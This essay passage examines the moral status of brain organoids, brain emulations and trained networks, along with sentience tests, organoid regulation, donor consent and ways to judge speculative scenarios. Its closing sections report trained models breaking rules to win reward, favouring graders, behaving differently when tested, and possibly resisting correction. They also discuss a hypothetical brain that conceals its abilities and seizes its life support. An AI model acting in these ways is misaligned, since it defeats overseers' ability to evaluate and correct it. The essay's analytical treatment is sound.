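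Cognitive sophistication is a second ground. Philosophers often reserve the word "person" for a being with capacities such as reasoning, autonomy and self-awareness. People who think it is always wrong to kill one individual to benefit others usually apply this rule only to persons. Most countries, for example, allow harmful experiments on mice, although mice are almost certainly conscious.

Human origin might also matter. It could explain why people protect a newborn baby more than an adult pig, even though the pig can solve more problems. But a blood sample is also made of human cells, and nobody thinks it has interests, so human cells alone are not enough. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) describes the view that organoids are neither simply subjects nor simply objects, partly because of their link to the people whose cells they came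 from. That link gives the donor a claim even if the tissue has none.

| Ground | Organoid | Brain emulation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | right kind of cells, probably not the right organisation | depends on whether a simulated brain has experiences | depends on whether so different a design can have experiences |
| Cognitive sophistication | very little today | as much as the original person | a great deal in some fields, with self-awareness in dispute |
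| Human origin | grown from human cells | copied from a person, but contains no cells | trained on human writing, but contains no cells |

A faithful brain emulation would have the strongest claim to moral status overall. It would have a person's memories and plans, and might well ask its operators not to delete it. Someone who agrees with Searle that a simulation has no mind would still reject the claim. Trained networks have the most impressive abilities so far, but on the sentience view they have no moral status unless they feel something.

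Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, adopts a standard from the philosopher Henry Shevlin that covers all three. An unfamiliar being gains moral status if it shares the morally important mental capacities of a familiar being that already has that status, such as a person or an ape. This is fair to unusual minds, but people still have to agree on which capacities are important.

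### What advanced cognition would add

Koplin and Savulescu argue that tissue with advanced cognition would have more interests than tissue that merely feels:

1. A being's interests depend on what it can experience and want.
2. A merely conscious organoid could have an interest in feeling well and avoiding suffering, but probably in little else.
3. An organoid with advanced cognition could also have social and emotional needs, and suffer if nobody met them.
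4. If it were self-conscious, it could have desires about its own future, so even a painless death would harm it.

Experiments on such an organoid would therefore need a stronger justification. Koplin and Savulescu think an organoid would be unlikely to develop these capacities without sensing and acting on its surroundings. But connecting organoids to sensors, robots and simulated worlds is a central aim of organoid intelligence, so the problem would most likely arise in that research.

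They propose three levels of protection. Organoids that could not plausibly be conscious would need only the ordinary rules for human tissue. For those that might be conscious, researchers would have to show that no alternative would work, use as few organoids as possible and minimize suffering. For those that might have advanced cognition, researchers would also have to screen for unexpected abilities and meet any needs that came with those abilities.

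Koplin and Savulescu would also forbid making an organoid more sophisticated than the research requires. This rule would restrain most medical work but not organoid intelligence research, because its purpose is to produce greater cognitive ability.

### Would a superhuman being matter more than a person?

If greater cognitive capacity can raise moral status, a being far above the human level might have stronger moral claims than a person. Philosophers have discussed this possibility mainly for enhanced humans.

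Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act, and answer to others for their actions, has crossed it, and greater ability does not raise their moral status further. This fits the way people treat one another, since a brilliant physicist has no greater right to life than anyone else. Nicholas Agar thinks a higher status is possible. People rank mice above stones because mice can feel, and persons above mice because persons can also reason, so it would be surprising if the ranking stopped at the human level. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create beings with this higher status, because they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit.

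The threshold view seems more plausible for abilities such as mathematics, because being able to prove harder theorems does not make someone's pain worse or their life more precious to them. But defenders of this view have to explain why the threshold lies at a level that most human adults happen to reach, and why babies, who fall below it, deserve full protection.

Koplin and Savulescu distinguish two ways moral status could come in degrees. On one view, everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, but some beings can suffer more than others. On the other, the same interest counts for more if it belongs to a more sophisticated being, so only this view makes a superhuman mind more important in itself.

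Even under the first view, such a mind could have very large claims. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through about six weeks of suffering in one hour, so it might be right to help it before a person in similar pain. A million copies would have a million separate claims. But a superhuman system that felt nothing would have no claims based on suffering under either view.

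### Why there is no test for sentience

Biologists usually look for signs of feeling in an animal's behaviour, such as whether it guards a wound. *Neural organoids*, a British report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, describes a review that assessed crabs, octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. The review influenced the decision to give these animals legal protection.

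An organoid in a dish has almost no behaviour to observe. Connecting it to a game gives it some, but moving a paddle does not require feelings. Language models, by contrast, can describe pain fluently, but they learned to do so from text by people who had felt it, so their descriptions are weak evidence that they feel it too.

One alternative is to compare the tissue with a fetus. Koplin and Savulescu cite estimates that consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of pregnancy and the perception of pain at around 30. To be cautious, they would treat an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembled a fetal brain at 20 weeks. In 2026, Pașca's laboratory grew human grafts in mice engineered to lack most of their own cortex. The grafts reached roughly the maturity of a six-month fetus, which is past the 20-week point, but they lacked the layers of a normal cortex. Whether such tissue meets the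 20-week threshold therefore depends on which features one compares.

Another approach is to measure activity. Doctors can send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and calculate how complex the electrical response is. The result, called the perturbational complexity index, is high in people who are awake and falls under anaesthesia. Boyd reports that simple cultures of cortical cells also had positive scores, which, taken at face value, would suggest some consciousness. Drugs that should have raised the scores had no effect. By some accounts, even sediment could score above zero, so a positive score is very weak evidence of consciousness in anything other than a person.

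Theories of consciousness disagree, so they do not settle the matter. Integrated information theory requires a unified whole, which a small organoid might be to a slight degree. Global workspace theory requires a system to broadcast information widely among its parts, and higher-order theories require it to represent its own mental states. Nobody has shown that an organoid does either. Boyd adds that nearly all the evidence for these theories comes from adults who can report what they experience. An organoid might be organised so differently that a test based on adult brains would wrongly detect consciousness or fail to detect it.

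Boyd suggests looking at how information flows through the tissue and comparing the pattern with those in animals. Flat cultures resemble the loose nerve networks of jellyfish. In some organoids, activity flows mainly in one direction, a little like in a roundworm's nervous system. Insects have loops that feed signals back to earlier stages, and these loops support working memory and selective attention. The comparison may be a good way to predict what tissue could learn, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the tissue feels anything.

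### Why most scientists think organoids feel nothing

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics finds broad agreement that current organoids are not sentient, because they lack the necessary biological complexity. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which describes a November 2025 meeting of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates in California, gives more specific reasons. Organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that mammals seem to need for consciousness. Unless researchers transplant them, they also have no sense organs, muscles or body to regulate.

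These are good reasons for doubt about an ordinary organoid, but some are weaker for newer tissue. Pașca's laboratory has joined four organoids, including a thalamic and a cortical one, into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals. Carrying a signal from an injury is different from finding it unpleasant, and the legal scholar Alta Charo explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this model still lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

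An organoid's small number of neurons does not rule out sentience. The largest organoids have about as many neurons as a honeybee, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as possibly sentient. The comparison does not show that organoids feel anything, because a bee's neurons are far better organised and belong to an animal that has to find food and avoid danger.

### What the rules cover

British law controls the cells that go into an organoid more closely than the organoid itself. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers donated tissue but excludes material that scientists create from cells outside the body. Embryo law stops applying once a laboratory has turned an embryo into a stem cell line. Scientists who put human tissue into an animal need a licence under animal research law, but the official guidance on such experiments is based on a 2011 report that does not cover organoids.

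The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its report on 12 May 2026, with nine recommendations. It considers a new law premature while there is no sign of sentience, but wants the government to prepare options in case one becomes necessary. In the meantime, it recommends:

- national guidance on best practice, written jointly by regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientific groups
- a record of every organoid project at each institution, including companies, and talks about collecting the data nationally
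- updated guidance on human tissue in animals
- clearer consent forms for donors
- public consultation and more careful language from scientists
- refusal by tissue banks to supply projects abroad that would break British law or ethical standards

The council also lists features that may call for closer scrutiny: biological complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal, a connection to a body or computer that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings, transplants into animals at an early stage of development, and research that aims to enhance cognition or reproduce responses to pain. None of these would automatically stop a project. In October 2026 the council announced, in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, that it will lead work on national guidance.

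The most influential international rules come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Its guidelines are not law, but many funders and journals expect scientists to follow them. According to the Asilomar Conference, the guidelines require researchers to report work on organoids in a dish but do not require an ethics review, however complex the tissue is. The ISSCR's 2025 update changed only the guidelines for embryo models made from stem cells. An ISSCR working group had recommended that all research on three-dimensional versions of these models undergo review and have a defined time limit.

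In April 2025, China issued what appear to be the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, relying on an English commentary, reports that they call for specialised ethics committees and for several methods of monitoring brain organoids for signs of consciousness. They also restrict the mixing of human and animal cells in transplants, but give no numerical thresholds. Germany strictly controls embryonic stem cells but not reprogrammed adult cells, and US federal rules barely cover organoids made from reprogrammed cells.

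None of these rules sets a maximum size, lifespan or level of cognitive ability for an organoid. Limits on size or age would be easy to check, like the proposed time limits for embryo models, but they might block harmless medical research on large organoids and fail to cover a small one that was unusually well organised. Participants at Asilomar instead proposed making an ethics review compulsory for organoids with certain combinations of size, complexity and function. That seems better while nobody can test for sentience, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than an unnecessary ban. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation* reports that some universities' stem-cell committees already review all their brain organoid research.

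There is less agreement about who should apply such triggers worldwide. Participants at Asilomar wanted continuous international monitoring and mostly preferred guidance to binding rules, but they did not choose between a new organisation and an existing one. Greely, who attended, said in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that most people wanted something to look at the field, but that there was no obvious consensus on what "looking at" meant.

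### Donors who do not know

In July 2026, researchers argued in a *Nature* comment that donor consent is a more immediate problem than consciousness. People who give cells for medical research usually sign a broad consent form that allows future studies. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports that these forms rarely mention computing, so someone who gave tissue for cancer research might not imagine it being used in a commercial biocomputer.

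The comment's main example is the Havasupai, a Native American people whose members gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s and later discovered that scientists had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness. This led to a legal dispute and a loss of trust.

Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that the researchers want laboratories to first try to create new cell lines from people who explicitly agree to their cells being used for computing. If laboratories cannot do this, they should ask existing donors again. If neither is possible, an independent committee should decide whether to allow the use of old cells.

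This is sensible for new cell lines but harder to apply to old ones, because laboratories can keep a line indefinitely and often do not know who the donor was. Some donors would also prefer not to be contacted again. Once scientists have shared a cell line, a donor who changes their mind may be unable to stop its use.

### Companies that sell biocomputers

Companies already sell access to living neurons. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that Cortical Labs charges about $35,000 for a CL1, and that the Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to its neural tissue for about $1,000 a month. FinalSpark does not require customers to disclose how they plan to use the tissue.

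General laws on obtaining human cells apply to these companies, but none of the rules above gives a regulator specific power over what the tissue may learn or how long it may live. University ethics committees do not normally oversee private companies, and the conditions of public research grants bind only companies that accept them. Both companies work with bioethicists voluntarily.

The British recommendations would cover commercial research but would not be legally binding. They concern organoids and similar models, so it is unclear whether they would cover the flat cultures used in many biocomputers. Brain emulations and trained networks contain no tissue, so none of these rules would protect them even if they could suffer.

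## How can a serious scenario be told apart from science fiction?

In a 2019 article in The Conversation, the cognitive neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry went beyond the worry that organoids might suffer and imagined a laboratory-grown brain that surpasses people, hides its mind from them and takes control of its own life support. He conceded that this may sound like the opening of a bad science fiction plot, but saw no reason to assume it would always be unrealistic. He wanted researchers to limit the size and lifespan of organoids, or to agree on a moratorium.

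Sounding like fiction is weak evidence against a scenario. A computer that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would have sounded like fiction in 2019 too. It is more useful to check each of the scenario's claims separately.

### Six claims in one story

Thierry's scenario works only if all of these are true:

1. Brain tissue can keep growing for as long as someone supplies oxygen and nutrients.
2. Tissue that is large enough will begin to think, given time and input.
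3. It can sense the world and act on it.
4. Its abilities can pass the human level.
5. It would hide this from the people who look after it.
6. It could take over the equipment that keeps it alive.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited growth | stem cells keep dividing, and organoids can live for years | without blood vessels, organoids stop at a few millimetres | weak |
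| Thought from size | people think with neurons | a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain showed no thinking | weak |
| Contact with the world | cultures learn simple games, and human grafts in rats respond to touch | the connections carry little information | strong |
| Superhuman ability | no known law of nature forbids it | nobody has a design for a better brain | possible but unsupported |
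| Concealment | none from living tissue | organoids that learned to balance a pole lost the skill within 45 minutes | unsupported |
| Control of life support | a computer could run the pumps | someone would have to connect the tissue to that computer | unsupported |

Thierry supports the claim about growth by analogy with cells that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, whose descendants are still multiplying in laboratories around the world. But those are cancer cells, which have lost the controls that normally stop a cell from dividing, and mature neurons do not divide. Laboratories also grow Lacks's cells in thin layers or floating in liquid, so the cells avoid the lack of oxygen that kills the middle of a solid lump.

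Stem cells come closer to the idea of a brain that grows forever, because they can divide indefinitely. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told Scientific American that they provide "an indefinite supply of neural cells". But each new batch of neurons starts without anything the old one learned, so a laboratory that keeps making them is not growing a single brain.

Thierry's claim about survival is better supported. Paola Arlotta, whose laboratory grew the longest-lived organoids, told The New York Times (2025) that she saw no reason why they could not survive for very long periods. But they were no bigger than peppercorns. Thierry gave the maximum size as five or six millimetres in 2019, so after six years organoids lived much longer but were not noticeably larger.

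He argues for superhuman ability mainly by asking "why not?" Not knowing of an obstacle is a poor reason to expect success, especially when nobody knows how to begin. He argues for concealment by analogy with witnesses in court, whose lies are hard to detect. But a witness knows what the court believes and what would happen if it learned the truth. Tissue would need a similar understanding of its keepers to deceive them.

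### Why the grades should not be multiplied

Turning such grades into probabilities and multiplying them gives the chance that all six claims are true only if the claims are independent, so that learning that one is true would not change the chance of any other. If the claims are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the product is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%, but Trump won. The stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first seemed.

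For two claims A and B, the correct formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A is true)

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to human-sized tissue and a 2% chance to superhuman tissue. If tissue has to reach human size before it can become superhuman, the chance of both is 2%. Multiplying the two chances would give 0.2%, a tenth of the correct figure.

If six claims each have a 50% chance of being true and we don't know how they are connected, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 50%. Multiplying the probabilities also lets a critic make any scenario look hopeless by splitting it into more steps. The only safe rule is that a scenario cannot be more likely than its least likely claim. So good evidence that tissue can interact with the world doesn't make up for weak evidence that it can keep growing.

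### The "if and then" objection

Some philosophers think ethicists should spend much less time on scenarios like Thierry's. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement that begins with a possibility ("if we could do this") and ends with a consequence that seems to demand action now. By the time the writer reaches the consequence, they have stopped treating the possibility as uncertain. Thierry's argument has this form, since he moves from what tissue might one day become to a moratorium on present research.

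Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on implausible futures. The recent debate about donor consent illustrates this well, because it concerns cells that laboratories already use but gets far less attention than arguments about conscious organoids.

Nordmann also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning it breaks no law of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning people can build it. A superhuman brain in a tank may well be physically possible, but nobody has shown that it is technically possible. He contrasts such cases with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume any scientific breakthrough.

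One of Nordmann's examples shows how hard it is to tell which futures are credible. According to the minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain implant at 2 bits per minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a few years later, and at that rate of progress communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let people with severe paralysis produce 62 and 78 words per minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was right that such devices do not read thoughts, since they decode attempts to speak, but the forecast of speed was wrong mainly about the date.

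Nordmann also criticised Bostrom's argument that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. In Nordmann's view, uncertainty is not a good enough reason to take something seriously. Trained networks have since made Bostrom's advice look wise, but the criticism of his reasoning still has some force. One could have argued the same way for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build goods from individual molecules. In 2007 some people were urging society to prepare for it within 20 to 50 years, and nobody has built it yet.

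Defenders of speculation reply that if ethicists wait until a technology is certain, their advice will come too late. They add that a severe outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as 1,000 certain deaths. This second argument is good when the probability has some basis. If the probability is only a guess, someone can make any story seem urgent by imagining a larger disaster.

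Speculation can also be useful without predicting anything. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact could wrongly restrict speculative work.

In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, a piece for the Oxford Martin School, Maslen (2015) sensibly proposes that the more features of a technology an ethicist has to guess, the more the work should stay theoretical and avoid practical recommendations. Thierry had to guess nearly everything about the superhuman brain, so that part of the article cannot justify a moratorium. The concern that organoids might suffer requires fewer guesses and could support limits by itself.

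### One word with two meanings

Words such as "sentient" also make scenarios about living tissue seem better supported than they are. The DishBrain paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, defines "sentient" as being "responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". By that definition, a thermostat that learns when a household wakes up would count as sentient. Most readers would take the word to mean that the cells had feelings.

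Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, disputed the central claim that a single layer of cells could display intelligent and sentient behaviour. The letter's thirty signatories argued that the widespread negative reaction among scientists was legitimate, despite the favourable press coverage.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denied overselling the work and said they had meant the word to be deflationary. Kagan also told Cosmos that the team had debated the word at length. The free energy principle gives technical meanings to many everyday words. For example, the "surprise" of an event with probability p is −ln p, the same formula as a language model's loss on a token, and does not mean being startled. Kagan and colleagues suggested that papers include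 glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard terms.

The team defined "sentience", which is a fair defence of the paper but a weaker defence of its title, because far more people saw the title than the definition. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word altogether because it so easily causes confusion. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described the result more clearly in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), calling the research robust and interesting, but "not SciFi style intelligence in a dish".

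The ambiguity of "sentient" matters because it can hide a gap in an argument. For example, someone might argue that cultured neurons are sentient, that sentient beings want to live, and that a large culture would therefore protect its life support. The first premise is true only if "sentient" means responsive, but the second is plausible only if it means having feelings, so the conclusion does not follow.

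One way to tell them apart is to replace disputed words with measurements. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* reports that the control groups in the *Pong* experiment hit the ball an average of 0.7 to 0.9 times before missing, while the trained cells hit it 1.0 to 1.1 times. Those results give little support to a scenario in which a brain seizes control of its life support.

### Dismissing a danger too early

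Lavazza and Chinaia (2023), in *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues*, call exaggerated fear "moral hype" and warn that the reaction against it can also go too far.

A single article can overstate both the promise and the danger of engineered neural systems. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) mentions the ethics of using living tissue that can feel pain, although most scientists think organoids feel nothing. It also correctly reports that a system built with organoids reads Braille with 83% accuracy, but the same classifier scored 82% without them.

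Researchers who work with organoids tend to make the opposite error. Lavazza and Chinaia interviewed 21 of them and found that they generally did not expect even rudimentary sentience soon, and perhaps not in the distant future either. One said that organoids look like something you take out of your nose. This comparison may usefully counter the phrase "mini-brain", but the appearance of tissue is a poor guide to what it can do.

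A reassurance can also go out of date quickly. On 18 October 2022, a group of ethicists and scientists led by the bioethicist Insoo Hyun wrote that public concerns about conscious organoids were biologically unfounded and would remain so for the foreseeable future. One of their reasons was that organoids had no systematic sensory input or means of acting on their surroundings. Six days earlier, on the same day the DishBrain paper appeared, the team that transplanted human organoids into rats had reported that the tissue responded to input from the animals' senses and could drive their behaviour.

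Neither experiment showed consciousness, and Hyun's group had other reasons for its reassurance, such as the tissue's small size and simple structure. But one reason had become much weaker before the reassurance was published. By November 2025, Hyun was telling The New York Times that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain. A reassurance is more useful if it lists the findings that would overturn it, so that readers know when to stop relying on it.

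### What fiction can contribute

Novelists imagined computers made of living neurons long before anyone sold one. In *Starfish* (1999), by Peter Watts, slabs of cultured neurons called smart gels run important systems. One controls the ventilation in an underground railway station. It has learned to turn on the fans by watching a clock on the wall, though everyone assumes that it responds to passengers. When the clock breaks, the fans stay off and people suffocate.

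*Starfish* illustrates a real way that learning systems fail. A system that learns from feedback may rely on any signal that happened to accompany success in training, and nobody may notice until that signal disappears. In 2018, researchers found that a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on clues about which hospital had taken the image. The novel would have shown a reader what to look for, but the evidence that this happens comes from the X-ray study.

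After the DishBrain experiment, Watts returned to the subject in *The Pong Imperative* (2022), an essay on his website. It starts from the idea that cultured neurons learn to make their input predictable, which is a different aim from survival. If a culture received predictable pulses each time it reduced its own supply of nutrients, it might learn to starve itself. Watts labels this speculation, but it is specific enough to test in a dish.

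The essay also shows that Thierry's scenario assumes the brain would want to secure its life support, as an animal would. Animals inherit that urge from ancestors who survived, whereas a culture trained with predictable pulses has no obvious source for it. A very capable system might still protect itself as a means to another goal, but that is a separate argument and applies only to a system that can plan.

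Stories can also support an argument by analogy. The philosopher Ian Stoner discusses a short story by Eileen Gunn in which an office worker buys radical genetic enhancements to get a job in middle management. Readers can see that the enhancements are unlikely to improve her life. Stoner argues that real people are in a position similar enough to hers to conclude that such enhancements would probably be a mistake for them too. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the positions are, which has to be established with facts from outside the story.

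Fiction is a bad guide to probability because writers choose events for their drama, and added detail makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. That cannot be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a suspension is also a case of a suspension.

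### Five tests for a scenario

Kagan told Scientific American that "you move from science fiction to science once you can work on the problem". This is a reasonable first test, but it is too easy to pass. Alchemists worked on turning lead into gold for centuries without a method that could succeed, and people can teach neurons *Pong* without making any progress towards a superhuman brain.

The cases above suggest five stricter tests:

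- **Mechanism:** does the scenario explain how each step would cause the next?
- **Obstacles:** does it identify what stands in the way, and how someone might overcome it?
- **Early sign:** is there something measurable that should appear before the danger does?
- **Date or rate:** does it say when, or how fast the relevant quantity is changing?
- **Contrary result:** what observation would make its supporters less confident?

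The table applies them to two scenarios: one in which people lose control of trained networks, and Thierry's.

| Test | Trained networks | Living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | training strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating | feedback changes how cells fire, but nobody knows how this would lead to superhuman thought |
| Obstacles | safety training, monitoring and limits on access | short lives, variation, low processing power and poor connections |
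| Early sign | agents break rules to score well, as in the Hugging Face attack | tissue keeps a skill for weeks and applies it to a new task, which nobody has reported |
| Date or rate | the length of tasks that models can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026 | no date, and organoids in a dish are hardly larger than in 2019 |
| Contrary result | further reinforcement learning stops making models favour the grader | larger organoids with working blood vessels learn no better than small ones |

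The scenario about trained networks has a plausible mechanism and early signs to support it. Its timing is less well supported, because we can't tell from the rate of progress on programming tasks when a system could resist correction, and informed forecasters disagree widely. A reassuring test result would also be hard to interpret, since some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

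Living tissue does worst on mechanism. The obstacles in the table come from Talavera and Ulmann, and experts disagree about how serious they are. Feng Guo, who helped build Brainoware, told The New York Times that the death of organoids is a typical engineering problem. The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks trying to match silicon AI with organoids is misguided, because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and cannot be trained to do just anything. His view would lose support if cultures learned a wide range of unnatural tasks as readily as they learn to follow a smell.

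Hyun suggests watching for memory and continuity of experience, partly because tissue that remembered pain might dread its return. Memory is easier to measure. Laboratories could retest each trained culture after a day, a week and a month, and publish the results along with the culture's size and age.

Thierry's scenario is impossible to test if a mind that conceals itself would show no signs, because the absence of signs could not then count against it. The scenario could be tested if deception developed gradually, appearing first in less capable tissue that did it badly. Researchers could then look for cultures that perform differently when the experimenters change what they record. Researchers already run tests of this kind on trained networks, and some models have failed them.

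A scenario that fails these tests may still come true, so it makes sense to match the response to the evidence. Publishing measurements of memory and size takes little effort and would give some warning if tissue began to improve quickly. A moratorium would delay medical research that could help patients now, so it needs much stronger support than Thierry's scenario provides.
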